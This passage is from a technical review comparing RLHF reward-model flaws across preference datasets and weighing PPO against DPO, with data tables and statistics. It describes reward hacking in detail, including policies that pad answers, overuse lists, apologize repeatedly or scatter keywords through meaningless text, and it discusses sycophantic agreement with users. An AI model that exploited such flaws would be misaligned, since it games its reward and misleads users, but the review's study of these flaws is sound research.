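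Training on human labels removes only part of the problem, because a model still judges the results. Rafailov and colleagues trained on human labels but used GPT-4 as the judge. Its preferences differ from those of the people who labelled the pairs, which could explain some of the decline they measured. Fu and Xue also trained their proxies on human labels, but their judge was a 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same preference data, so it may have picked up the same biases.

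A more direct test, which none of these experiments ran, would be to train policies on the original human labels of several datasets, using the same models and training method, and have people judge the responses at increasing KL divergence. The judges for each dataset would have to apply the same standard as its original annotators, or a change of standard could look like a loss of quality.

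## Do models exploit the same flaws whichever dataset trained the reward model?

Reward hacking occurs when a policy exploits a reward model's flaws to earn high scores. A policy can exploit different flaws on two datasets even when quality rises and falls the same way on both. For example, it might pad its answers on one and copy its source text on the other. The best-studied flaw, a preference for long responses, appears with most helpfulness datasets, though its strength varies a lot. Other flaws depend more on the dataset.

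### Length in the data

Dong and colleagues measured the average length, in tokens, of the chosen and rejected responses in each dataset they filtered. Tokens are the words and word fragments a language model processes.

| Dataset | Chosen | Rejected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 173.6 | 88.8 | 1.95 |
| UltraFeedback | 279.5 | 211.1 | 1.32 |
| HelpSteer | 116.4 | 89.3 | 1.30 |
| HH-RLHF | 82.2 | 73.6 | 1.12 |
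| PKU-SafeRLHF | 70.4 | 74.6 | 0.94 |
| Capybara | 348.4 | 401.9 | 0.87 |
| OpenOrca | 165.4 | 260.5 | 0.63 |

In SHP, the comments that Reddit users prefer are almost twice as long as the ones they are paired with, while the difference in HH-RLHF is slight. In the last three datasets, the rejected responses are longer. GPT-4 judged Capybara, OpenOrca and UltraFeedback, so datasets with the same judge can differ in whether the preferred or rejected responses are longer.

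These averages don't show how often the longer response wins, because a few very long responses can raise an average. Longer responses may also be better. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4 preferred detailed answers to concise ones but marked down an answer pasted three times, so it apparently rewarded extra information, not just length.

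Dong and colleagues also checked whether reward models give longer responses higher scores. They sampled several responses to each of 2,000 prompts and correlated each response's length with its score. The average correlation was 0.19 for UltraRM, the reward model released with UltraFeedback, and 0.06 for their own reward model, trained on all ten datasets they collected. They suggest that adding datasets with shorter chosen responses partly explains the difference, but the two reward models also started from different language models.

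### How much of the gain is length?

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of PPO's improvement comes from longer responses, using 7-billion-parameter Llama models and three datasets. WebGPT has 19,600 human comparisons of answers to open questions, and the StackExchange sample has 100,000 pairs labelled by votes. RLCD has 40,000 synthetic pairs based on prompts from HH-RLHF. A language model generated the responses in RLCD, with instructions such as "generate unhelpful outputs" for the rejected ones.

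Comparing average scores before and after PPO can't separate better responses from longer ones. Singhal and colleagues therefore sorted the responses into bands 20 tokens wide and compared the SFT model with the PPO policy inside each band:

gain within bands = Σ (n_b / N) · (average PPO score in band b − average SFT score in band b)

Here n_b is the number of responses in band b from both models together, and N is the total number of responses. The sum runs over all bands.

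Suppose the SFT model writes 80 short responses with an average score of 1.0 and 20 long ones with an average of 2.0. After PPO, the policy writes 20 short ones averaging 1.1 and 80 long ones averaging 2.1. The overall average has risen from 1.2 to 1.9, but the average within each length group has risen by only 0.1. So a seventh of the 0.7 gain comes from better scores at the same length, and the rest comes from writing more long responses.

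The table gives results for the three datasets. Win rates are against the SFT model, as judged by a panel of simulated annotators built from OpenAI models.

| | WebGPT | StackExchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before and after PPO (tokens) | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain within bands | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| The same, with a stronger KL penalty | 15.1% | 56.5% | 19.1% |
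| Pairs in which the longer response is chosen | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Win rate of ordinary PPO | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate of PPO with a length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate of the longest of 8 SFT responses | 48% | 57% | 52% |

PPO lengthened responses on every dataset, so the finding replicates in direction but not in size. The share of the gain not explained by length ranges from 2% to 53%. DPO also lengthened responses on all three datasets (from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, for example), so the effect isn't specific to PPO.

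Some of the variation probably comes from the experimental setup. On WebGPT, PPO lengthened the responses so much that few length bands contained many responses from both models, and the 2% figure is based on that small overlap. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the share was 15%. On StackExchange, the SFT model's responses were already close to the 256-token limit, so PPO could gain little by lengthening them. The gap between WebGPT and StackExchange might be smaller with a higher limit.

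### A reward for length alone

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that looks only at length:

R(y) = 1 − | length(y) / L − 1 |

L is a target length, set separately for each dataset. If L is 120 tokens, a 120-token response earns 1, and responses of 60 or 180 tokens each earn 0.5. The formula ignores a response's content, but in the simulated comparisons it did about as well as a learned reward model on all three datasets. With 500 test prompts per dataset, differences of one or two points could be due to chance.

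Training a policy on length alone must change more than the length of its answers, so its wins don't simply show that annotators like long answers. On WebGPT, the length-only policy wrote 118 tokens on average and won 56% of its comparisons, while picking the longest of eight SFT responses gave 141 tokens and won only 48%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discourages repetition and other odd text, so the policy has to fill the extra space with description. Without the penalty, the length-only policy won 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

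StackExchange is again the exception, because picking the longest response there had a 57% win rate, almost as high as any kind of training achieved. A researcher with only that dataset could have concluded that PPO helps by selecting for length, which the other two datasets contradict.

### A slight imbalance can become a strong bias

A dataset's length imbalance is a poor predictor of how strongly the reward model will favour length. WebGPT has the smallest imbalance of the three datasets, with the longer response preferred only 55.7% of the time. Yet its reward model had the strongest correlation with length, and its policy gained the least from features other than length.

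To find out why, Singhal and colleagues tracked how confidently each reward model ranked each training pair over several passes through the data. For most pairs, confidence stayed near zero, so the model never learned to tell the two responses apart. In most of the pairs it ranked confidently and correctly, the chosen response was the longer one, and its confident mistakes usually favoured the longer response too. The model may therefore learn to rely on length from a small group of easy pairs when it learns little from the rest of the dataset. This pattern was clearest on WebGPT.

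The preference for length also depends on what the annotators were asked to judge, so different parts of HH-RLHF can produce opposite length biases. Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on HH-RLHF's harmlessness data and found a correlation with length of about −0.3. PPO against that model did not lengthen responses. They suggest that short responses, such as declining to answer, are often harmless. The policy's responses eventually started to look strange, so the reward model had other flaws.

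### Reward models that agree until optimization begins

Even reward models trained on the same data can lead a policy in different directions. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The models at each size differed only in their random seed, which also determined their sample of pretraining text. The researchers then fine-tuned each model five times for each of three tasks, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

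For two of the three tasks, the reward models learned from preference pairs. One task used pairs of summaries from TL;DR, and the other used 44,000 comparisons from the helpful part of HH-RLHF. The third task was to write summaries consistent with a news article, and its reward models learned instead from labels that mark whether one text follows from another.

The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out data, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time on both preference tasks. Reinforcement learning on TL;DR increased the disagreement, especially when the KL penalty was weak. Reward models also gave lower scores to responses picked by a model from another pretraining run than to those picked by a model from their own run.

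The flaws that the policies exploited differed by task:

| Task | What the policy learned to do | What the training data showed |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness (HH-RLHF) | Write lists in about half of its responses | Lists in about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses |
| Summaries (TL;DR) | Write summaries twice as long and copy more from the post | A slight preference for longer summaries and for copying |
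| Factual summaries | Write short summaries with fewer numbers | Not measured, as there were no preference pairs |

In the TL;DR result, as in those of Singhal and colleagues, a slight tendency in the data became a strong one in the policy. The tendency to write lists is harder to explain, because lists were equally common among preferred and rejected responses. An audit that looked only for differences between the two groups would have missed it. The choice of policy model may also have affected which flaw appeared. Eisenstein and colleagues used an instruction-tuned PaLM 2 model for helpfulness and a T5 model for both kinds of summary, so their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the dataset.

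The factuality flaw rewards shorter summaries, whereas the usual length bias rewards longer responses. A summary that says less has fewer chances to be wrong, just as a refusal has fewer chances to be harmful.

### Lists, jargon and apologies

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) extended the list of flaws in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, which tested four reward models trained on the Skywork mixture. To isolate one feature at a time, they had a language model rewrite a response to exaggerate that feature, for example by adding jargon, and then rewrite the result back to normal. Because the model had rewritten both versions, traces of rewriting couldn't explain a difference in score. Three people judged each of 100 such pairs per feature.

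The reward models' choices differed from the human majority's on 39.4% of pairs across five features. The rate was above 50% for jargon and vagueness, which is worse than chance. It was about 15% for lists, because people also tended to prefer the structured version. Whether a preference for lists is a flaw therefore depends partly on the readers and the prompts.

In a sample of 2,500 Skywork training pairs, the response with a list won 65.5% of the time when the other had none. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. Again, a small bias in the data accompanied a larger error in the reward model. But all four reward models were trained on the same collection, so the experiment can't show whether training on HelpSteer3 or UltraFeedback would produce the same preference for jargon.

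*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a more extreme example. A reward model gave high scores to responses containing apologies, and the policy exploited this by apologizing repeatedly until training collapsed. Huang and colleagues don't name the dataset when they describe this case. Their dialogue experiments used prompts from UltraFeedback and scores from an existing reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2. If the case came from those experiments, the label "trained on UltraFeedback" would misidentify the source of the bias, because the preference judgements came from elsewhere.

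Other recent examples also show that these flaws occur, but not how common they are on a given dataset. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) shows overcautious and long-winded responses but labels them only as "general dialogue". *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) describes policies that scattered high-scoring technical words through meaningless text, or wrote at length about Caribbean travel without giving the price comparison the user had asked for.

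### Flattery

Flattery of the user is one flaw that researchers have compared directly across datasets. An early study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), examined the helpful part of HH-RLHF and found that a response's match with the user's beliefs and biases was consistently one of the best predictors of which response annotators preferred. Annotators also favored truthful responses, so the two preferences conflicted whenever a user was mistaken.

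Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated valid claims from invalid and contested ones, because agreeing with a user who is right isn't flattery. They sampled up to 50,000 examples each from HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, a newer dataset with annotators in five countries. A language model rated how far each response agreed with the user's claim, on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit endorsement. The table shows, in percentage points, how often the preferred response agreed more than the other response, minus how often it agreed less.

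| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Factual, valid | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Moral or interpersonal, contested | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Moral or interpersonal, invalid | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Low stakes | +12.5 | +7.8 | +1.0 |
| High stakes | +2.9 | +16.3 | +1.8 |

All three datasets favour agreement, but only slightly, and ties were the most common result in each. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also cite work by Cheng and colleagues, who found small differences in the same direction in four datasets.

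In the cases that matter most, where a user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, Chatbot Arena's visitors strongly favoured the more agreeable response, HH-RLHF's crowdworkers barely favoured it, and Community Alignment's annotators leaned towards the less agreeable one. When the stakes were higher, the preference for agreement was stronger on Chatbot Arena and weaker on HH-RLHF. Some of these results may rest on little more than 100 comparisons, so chance could move a single figure by ten points or more. The overall direction was the same when two other language models did the rating.

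Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the annotators' role matters. Visitors to Chatbot Arena vote on answers to their own questions, while HH-RLHF's crowdworkers played the part of a user. If that is right, a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena would be more likely than one trained on Community Alignment to favour responses that endorse a user's bad behaviour. But they compared only the labels, and the experiments on length and lists show that a reward model can magnify patterns in the labels or add new ones. The Skywork reward models preferred flattering responses about as often as people did, but often disagreed with people about which ones.

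### Do the remedies carry over?

Singhal and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce length bias on all three of their datasets. The first four change PPO, and the last three change the reward model's training data. Each cell shows the average response length in tokens and the win rate against ordinary PPO.

| Remedy | WebGPT | StackExchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary PPO) | 230, 50% | 257, 50% | 94, 50% |
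| Stronger KL penalty | 120, 45% | 250, 45% | 97, 43% |
| Rescale the rewards | 128, 49% | 249, 46% | 82, 41% |
| Subtract a length penalty | Training failed | Training failed | 72, 44% |
| Leave out long responses | 127, 48% | Training failed | Training failed |
| Balance the pairs by length | No result | 148, 57% | 82, 44% |
| Add mismatched pairs | 139, 49% | 256, 58% | 112, 44% |
| Keep only low-confidence pairs | 141, 44% | 244, 44% | 97, 50% |

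Every win rate outside 48–50% differs significantly from 50%. The simulated annotators may favour longer answers, which would put any remedy that shortens answers at a disadvantage, but the results differ too much between datasets for this to explain them fully.

Balancing means discarding pairs until the longer response wins as often as the shorter one, whatever the difference in length. It worked very well on StackExchange, where responses became shorter than the SFT model's and won 57% of comparisons with ordinary PPO. On WebGPT, balancing removed the reward model's preference for length, but its accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, so it had learned almost nothing without length to go by. On RLCD, the reward model's correlation with length barely changed, from 0.67 to 0.62, and the policy got worse. Balancing seems to need a dataset with something besides length that is easy to learn. It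 also leaves fewer pairs to train on, which may explain part of the lost accuracy on WebGPT.

The mismatched pairs train the reward model to favor relevance by ranking a prompt's own rejected response above a good response to a different prompt. Training on these pairs reduced the correlation between the model's scores and response length on all three datasets without lowering its accuracy. On RLCD, however, the policy trained against the improved reward model wrote longer responses than before and lost more often than it won.

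Another remedy is an ensemble, which combines the scores of several reward models so that one model's mistake counts for less. Coste and colleagues reported good results with ensembles on AlpacaFarm, using labels from a gold model. Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles of five on human-labelled data and were less optimistic. On TL;DR, with the largest reward models and best-of-n, responses chosen by a single reward model beat the SFT model's 85.3% of the time. The rate was 87.3% for ensembles whose members shared a pretraining run and 90% for ensembles whose members were pretrained separately. With separate pretraining, quality also fell much less often under reinforcement learning. For helpfulness with best-of-n, a second judge rated both kinds of ensemble above single models, with no significant difference between the two. Ensembles helped little with factual summaries.

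An ensemble corrects only the mistakes its members don't share. All the reward models for factual summaries rewarded brevity, and the ensembles for the other two tasks still led to lists and overlong summaries. When a policy moves far from the training data, all the members can be wrong in the same way, so their agreement isn't evidence that the score is right.

Bharadwaj and colleagues instead targeted known flaws by adding training pairs in which the exaggerated response is the rejected one. This cut disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5% without harming scores on RewardBench. The method requires knowing the flaw in advance, and they tested it only on reward models trained on Skywork.

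Huang and colleagues ran a more recent test on two datasets. One of their comparison methods trains the reward model further on preference pairs before optimization, and another keeps updating its final layer during optimization. Both methods raised win rates by 1 to 3 points in dialogue experiments with UltraFeedback prompts but lowered them by 8 to 9 points on TL;DR. Their own method, which also gives the reward model access to the policy's internal states, improved results on both datasets. The two experiments used different policies and original reward models, so the reversal may not be due to the data alone.

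A remedy that worked on one dataset therefore shouldn't be trusted on another until it has been tested there. The test has to include the trained policy's own responses, because the lists on HH-RLHF and the longer responses on RLCD would not have shown up in the preference pairs or the reward model's accuracy.

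## Does PPO beat DPO on every dataset?

PPO usually beats DPO when both use the same stored preference pairs, but the margin ranges from clear to negligible. When DPO instead uses fresh responses from the model being trained, most of that lead disappears, and DPO beats PPO on both datasets in a large 2025 benchmark.

Xu and colleagues compared PPO with DPO in 2024 because ChatGPT and Claude had been trained by reinforcement learning against a reward model, while DPO models often led the academic benchmarks. Either DPO was the better algorithm or academic researchers were running PPO badly. Xu and colleagues concluded that PPO was better in every experiment they ran, but that it needs the right settings to outperform DPO.

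### HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF

On HH-RLHF, GPT-4 compared responses from Llama-2-7B models trained with PPO and DPO. It preferred PPO's response 42% of the time and DPO's 30% of the time, with 28% ties. Excluding ties, PPO won 58% of the comparisons. A reward model not used in training also scored PPO higher, with an average of 0.718, compared with 0.611 for DPO and 0.532 for the SFT model.

In iterative DPO, the policy generates new responses each round and a reward model labels them. This raised DPO's average score to 0.678, closing about 60% of the gap to PPO. PPO's lead also shrank in GPT-4's comparisons, where it won 36%, lost 28% and tied 36% against iterative DPO.

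The experiments on PKU-SafeRLHF show how much DPO's result can depend on preparation. To combine the dataset's separate helpfulness and safety labels, the researchers chose the more helpful response if both were safe, and otherwise the safer one. The models that scored the results came with the dataset, and helpfulness is measured relative to a model that the dataset's makers released.

| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
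|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after further fine-tuning on the dataset's safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe responses | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, first round | 86.7% | −3.22 |
| Iterative DPO, fourth round | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |
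| PPO after further fine-tuning on the dataset's safe responses | 99.6% | 4.47 |

On PKU-SafeRLHF, PPO's safety rate was 44 points higher than ordinary DPO's, but no higher than iterative DPO's. The SFT model had been trained on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset whose responses differ from those in PKU-SafeRLHF. Fine-tuning on the safe responses in PKU-SafeRLHF was enough to raise DPO's safety rate by 16 points.

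PPO's remaining advantage is helpfulness, but its size depends on which DPO model it is compared with. In Xu and colleagues' main comparison, PPO scored 1.69 for helpfulness and DPO scored −2.86. That DPO model was trained without the pairs in which both responses were safe, the only pairs whose labels reflected helpfulness. The DPO model trained with those pairs scored 2.46, higher than PPO, but only 80.8% of its responses were safe. PPO still led when given the same extra fine-tuning, scoring 4.47, and iterative DPO stayed unhelpful in every round. On this dataset, only PPO produced a model that was both very safe and more helpful than the released one.

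### A counterexample that needs an exact zero

Xu and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason to expect DPO to do worse. They proved that any policy PPO can reach with a reward model that fits the pairs as well as possible also minimizes the DPO loss, while some policies that minimize the DPO loss are out of PPO's reach. Their proof of the second part is the three-response counterexample described earlier, in which the only pair prefers the first response to the second. If a and b are the new policy's probabilities for the first two, the DPO loss is

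log(1 + (b/a)^β)

This is lowest whenever b is zero, even for a policy that gives the first response 10% of the time and the third 90%. PPO's KL penalty rules out that policy because the reference model never gives the third response.

The argument depends on that zero. Suppose the reference model gives the third response a probability of 0.001 and splits the rest equally between the other two. The formula that turns a policy into a reward, from the derivation of DPO, then shows which reward model would lead PPO to the same bad policy:

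r(third) − r(first) = β · log( (0.9 / 0.001) / (0.1 / 0.4995) ) ≈ 8.4 · β

With β = 0.05, the reward model only has to score the third response 0.42 points above the first. No pair in the dataset includes the third response, so nothing in the training data prevents this. More generally, if the reference model gives every response a nonzero probability, any policy that minimizes the DPO loss is also the best policy for some reward model that fits the pairs equally well. PPO and DPO then have the same set of possible solutions, including bad ones.

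The theorem doesn't show that PPO must beat DPO in practice, because real language models almost never give a text a probability of exactly zero. The two algorithms can still reach different solutions in training, because PPO's penalty applies to the third response as soon as the policy starts generating it, while the DPO loss depends only on the responses in the dataset. Only an experiment can show how much this difference matters on a given dataset.

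### Five datasets under one procedure

The broadest such experiment on stored pairs is the five-dataset comparison by Ivison and colleagues described earlier. They started every run from TÜLU 2 13B, an open SFT model built on Llama 2, and scored the results on 11 benchmarks. PPO had the higher overall average on all five datasets, by 0.6, 1.2, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.2 points.

PPO finished ahead five times out of five. If the algorithms were equally good and each result were a coin toss, one of them would win all five about 6% of the time. The sizes of the leads say more. Suppose the five datasets are a random sample from a larger population of preference datasets. The mean lead, m, is 0.68 points and the standard deviation, s, is 0.51. For n = 5 values, the 95% interval for the average lead over the whole population is

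m ± t · s / √n = 0.68 ± 2.78 · 0.51 / √5, or about 0.05 to 1.31

where t = 2.78 is the multiplier for a sample of five. The interval lies just above zero, which agrees with the finding by Ivison and colleagues that PPO's average advantage is statistically significant.

A developer with a new dataset needs a different interval, one that covers the result on a single further dataset:

m ± t · s · √(1 + 1/n) = 0.68 ± 2.78 · 0.51 · √1.2, or about −0.9 to 2.2

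This prediction interval includes zero. Under the same assumptions, DPO would outperform PPO on the sixth dataset about one time in seven. More datasets would make the average more certain without making the datasets more alike, so we could be almost sure that PPO outperforms DPO on average and still be unsure whether it will on a particular dataset. With 100 datasets and the same mean and standard deviation, the interval for the average would narrow to about 0.6 to 0.8, but the prediction interval would still run from −0.3 to 1.7.

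Both intervals are probably too narrow. Ivison and colleagues chose well-known datasets rather than random ones, and the five are not independent, since Nectar uses the same judge as UltraFeedback and some of the same prompts as HH-RLHF. Five values are also too few to check whether the leads are normally distributed, as the formulas assume.

Some of the variation in PPO's lead may come from random differences between training runs rather than from the datasets. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with ordinary DPO five times, changing only the random seed, and its accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 2.3 points. If each benchmark score in the five-dataset comparison varied half as much between runs, independently of the others, chance alone would give PPO's lead a standard deviation of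 about 0.5 points, almost exactly what was observed across the five datasets. The real lead could therefore be much the same on all of them, in which case the prediction interval mostly reflects random variation between training runs.

### Why one study finds a clear lead and the other finds none

When Xu and colleagues trained models on HH-RLHF and tested them on prompts from the same dataset, PPO beat DPO by 42% to 30% in GPT-4's comparisons. Ivison and colleagues also trained on HH-RLHF, but PPO led by only 0.1 points on their general benchmarks, most of which test skills that HH-RLHF hardly covers, such as coding and factual recall. The two studies also used different base models and settings.

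Algorithms can differ widely on the training task but hardly at all on other tasks. Li trained models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. At 1.5 billion parameters, the best and worst of five methods were 19.3 points apart on new problems of the same kind, but only 0.5 points apart on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. An online reinforcement learning algorithm came first on GSM8K, 8.9 points ahead of DPO, but fourth on MATH. An average over 11 broad benchmarks may therefore understate how differently PPO and DPO perform on the kind of prompt a dataset contains, though it is still the better measure for a developer who wants a general assistant.

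### Why the gap might vary between datasets

If the gap does vary between datasets, one likely reason is the distance between the stored responses and the policy. The safety results on PKU-SafeRLHF support this, because bringing the SFT model closer to the data helped DPO a lot. The most extreme case is CodeContest, a collection of competitive programming problems. Xu and colleagues used DPO to train a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model on its correct and incorrect solutions. After one pass through the data, the model wrote meaningless snippets and solved none of the test problems. The SFT model had solved 15.2%, and PPO, with test cases as its reward, reached 22.4%.

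Distance doesn't explain the five-dataset results well, though. PPO's lead was twice as large on UltraFeedback as on StackExchange, even though chatbots wrote the UltraFeedback responses and people wrote the StackExchange answers, which should be less like the policy's own text. Response quality doesn't explain the results well either. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) concludes that DPO's results depend mainly on the quality of the chosen responses and less on that of the rejected ones. If so, PPO should have its largest lead on HH-RLHF, where the responses come from early models, but its lead was smallest there.

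Reward model quality may explain why PPO's lead over DPO varies by dataset. PPO learns from the preference pairs only through a reward model, so a dataset that produces a poor reward model also limits PPO. HH-RLHF's labels are noisy, and reward models trained on them scored lower on chat than those trained on UltraFeedback. PPO led by 1.2 points on UltraFeedback and 0.1 on HH-RLHF, which fits this explanation. Nectar fits less well, since GPT-4 labeled both Nectar and UltraFeedback, but PPO led by only 0.3 points on Nectar.

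A better reward model doesn't guarantee PPO a larger lead either. Lambert, who worked on the five-dataset study, gives an example in *RLHF Roundup 2024*, a post in his newsletter Interconnects. After switching to PPO added 1.2 points, the team moved to a 70-billion-parameter reward model, which raised some benchmark scores but not others. Adding more reasoning prompts had equally mixed results.

Tuning effort can change the result more than either of these. Xu and colleagues began with PPO in batches of 64. They then rescaled the rewards within each batch relative to the model's predictions, used much larger batches, and slowly updated the reference model toward the policy instead of keeping it frozen. The table shows the average reward on HH-RLHF and the share of introductory problems solved within five attempts on APPS, another programming dataset.

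| Training | HH-RLHF (Llama-2-7B) | APPS (Code Llama 34B) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0.532 | 38.6% |
| PPO, basic settings | 0.706 | 18.0% |
| With rescaling | 0.716 | 38.1% |
| With larger batches as well | 0.716 | 42.3% |
| With a moving reference model as well | 0.718 | 44.4% |

On HH-RLHF, PPO's settings hardly mattered, and even basic PPO scored far above DPO's 0.611. On APPS, basic PPO solved less than half as many problems as the model it started from, but with better settings it solved more than that model. The datasets differed in how much tuning PPO needed, so a team that tried only basic settings on both would have wrongly concluded that PPO's benefit depends on the dataset.

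### The opposite result on the same dataset

*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) found that DPO beat PPO on both TL;DR and HH-RLHF, in a comparison of 17 algorithms across more than 3,500 training runs. All runs used Gemma models with 2 billion parameters, and each algorithm had the same search budget of three values for each of three settings. Two judge models, with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters, then compared each trained policy with the SFT model on 200 prompts.

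One of the other algorithms, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), matters for what follows. PPO trains an extra model, called a value model or critic, to predict how well a response will score, and rewards the policy for beating that prediction. GRPO leaves out the value model. It samples a group of N responses to the same prompt and compares each score with the group's average:

advantage of response i = r(x, y_i) − (1/N) · Σ r(x, y_j)

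If four responses to the sourdough question score 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5, the average is 1.0 and the advantages are +1.0, 0, −0.5 and −0.5. Training makes the first response more probable and the last two less so.

The table gives win rates over the SFT model in per cent, first from the smaller judge and then from the larger one.

| Algorithm | TL;DR | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 54 / 58 | 57 / 59 |
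| DPO | 62 / 69 | 67 / 69 |
| GRPO | 65 / 75 | 63 / 68 |
| IPO | 66 / 69 | 48 / 51 |

DPO leads PPO by 8 to 11 points in all four comparisons. With 200 prompts, the difference between two win rates has a standard error of about five points, so no single comparison is conclusive, and the four are not independent. IPO, the close relative of DPO that Tang and colleagues used, was among the best algorithms on TL;DR but no better than the SFT model on HH-RLHF, so its rank in a benchmark with only one of these datasets would depend heavily on which one.

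This seems to contradict Xu and colleagues, who found PPO ahead on HH-RLHF. But the version of DPO that Spangher and colleagues tested collects new preferences during training, so it resembles iterative DPO more than the standard algorithm, and PPO's lead over iterative DPO was already small in the earlier study. The hyperparameter search may also have suited PPO less well, because it covered the learning rate, KL penalty weight and sampling temperature but not the batch size, which made the largest difference on APPS once training was stable. The reward model also had only 2 billion parameters, and Spangher and colleagues note that training against a reward model gets harder when both models are small.

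Both papers could be right about their own experiments, because the algorithms called DPO were different. Summarizing the results as "PPO beats DPO on HH-RLHF" and "DPO beats PPO on HH-RLHF" would make them look like a failed replication on identical data.

### The case for DPO

A developer with a limited budget has good reasons to choose DPO even if PPO is slightly better, because DPO needs much less memory and training time. A finished dataset of pairs can also be reused to train another base model without further sampling or labelling, as *DCRM* (2025) points out.

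Better data also helped more than a better algorithm. DPO on UltraFeedback averaged 61.0 points, while PPO's best result on any of the other four datasets was 58.7. Switching from Chatbot Arena to UltraFeedback raised DPO's average by 6.3 points, while switching from DPO to PPO never added more than 1.2. Someone who can make only one improvement should usually choose better preference data. The benchmark average may also slightly overstate PPO's quality. In Interconnects, Lambert calls the PPO models "extremely yappy and a little unhinged" despite their high scores on AlpacaEval, including the version that corrects for length.

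The stronger argument is that most of PPO's lead seems to come from training on fresh responses, which DPO can use too. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this on NuminaMath problems, which have checkable answers, and on WildChat prompts, where an existing reward model scored the responses. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO and with several versions of DPO that differed only in how often the model generating the responses received the latest weights.

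The first two columns of results show accuracy after training on NuminaMath. The last two show scores after training on WildChat, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Training | NuminaMath | Math500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 33.9 | 47.4 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| DPO, no updates | 36.4 | 53.7 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| DPO, update every 10 steps | 39.4 | 57.2 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| DPO, update at every step | 39.6 | 58.7 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
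| GRPO | 38.8 | 58.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

DPO without updates came last among the trained models on both tasks, by a wide margin on WildChat. The responses it trained on came from the starting model, so even pairs that suit the policy at the beginning seem to become less useful as it changes. Tang and colleagues likewise found that online training reached a higher peak on all four of their datasets. DPO with updates at every step was about as good as GRPO. On Arena-Hard, GRPO led by about four points with GPT-4o as the judge, and DPO led by about four with an older GPT-4 model.

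These were collections of prompts, not preference datasets, and a reward model or an answer checker supplied all the judgements. The experiment shows that fresh responses help in mathematics as well as open-ended chat, but it doesn't test human labels. Lanchantin and colleagues also used only one starting model, and their DPO training often diverged suddenly until they changed the optimizer's settings. On WildChat, updating only every 100 steps was too unstable to use.

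Training on fresh responses makes DPO less simple. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) reports that iterative DPO consistently beats the standard version, but describes it as expensive because it requires repeatedly generating and labeling new responses. It also needs a judge or a reward model, which standard DPO was supposed to make unnecessary. Updating the model that generates the responses less often recovers some of the lost efficiency. If it changes only every 10 steps, many machines can generate the responses for all 10 steps in parallel. Each DPO training step also uses only two responses per prompt, rather than a whole group as in GRPO.

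The evidence on programming looks worse for DPO. When Xu and colleagues ran iterative DPO on APPS with the 34-billion-parameter model, it solved 34.2% of the introductory problems, fewer than the SFT model's 38.6% and PPO's 44.4%. Yet the test cases identified correct solutions almost perfectly, much like the answer checker in the mathematics experiment, where DPO did as well as GRPO. One difference between the experiments may explain the conflict, though nobody has tested this directly. On many APPS problems, the model never produced a correct solution, so Xu and colleagues used one from the dataset as the chosen response. Lanchantin and colleagues skipped such problems. The "fresh" pairs on APPS therefore included many chosen responses that the policy would hardly ever have written, which brings back the weakness that iterative DPO is meant to remove.

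### What developers use now

By 2026, few developers faced a simple choice between PPO and DPO. *WildTrace* (2026) describes the typical recipe as supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, for which GRPO is widely used. The reinforcement learning stage often uses checkable answers instead of preferences. In *OLMo-Detect* (2026), models with 7 and 13 billion parameters go through DPO on preference pairs, then PPO on mathematics problems and instructions whose results a program can verify.

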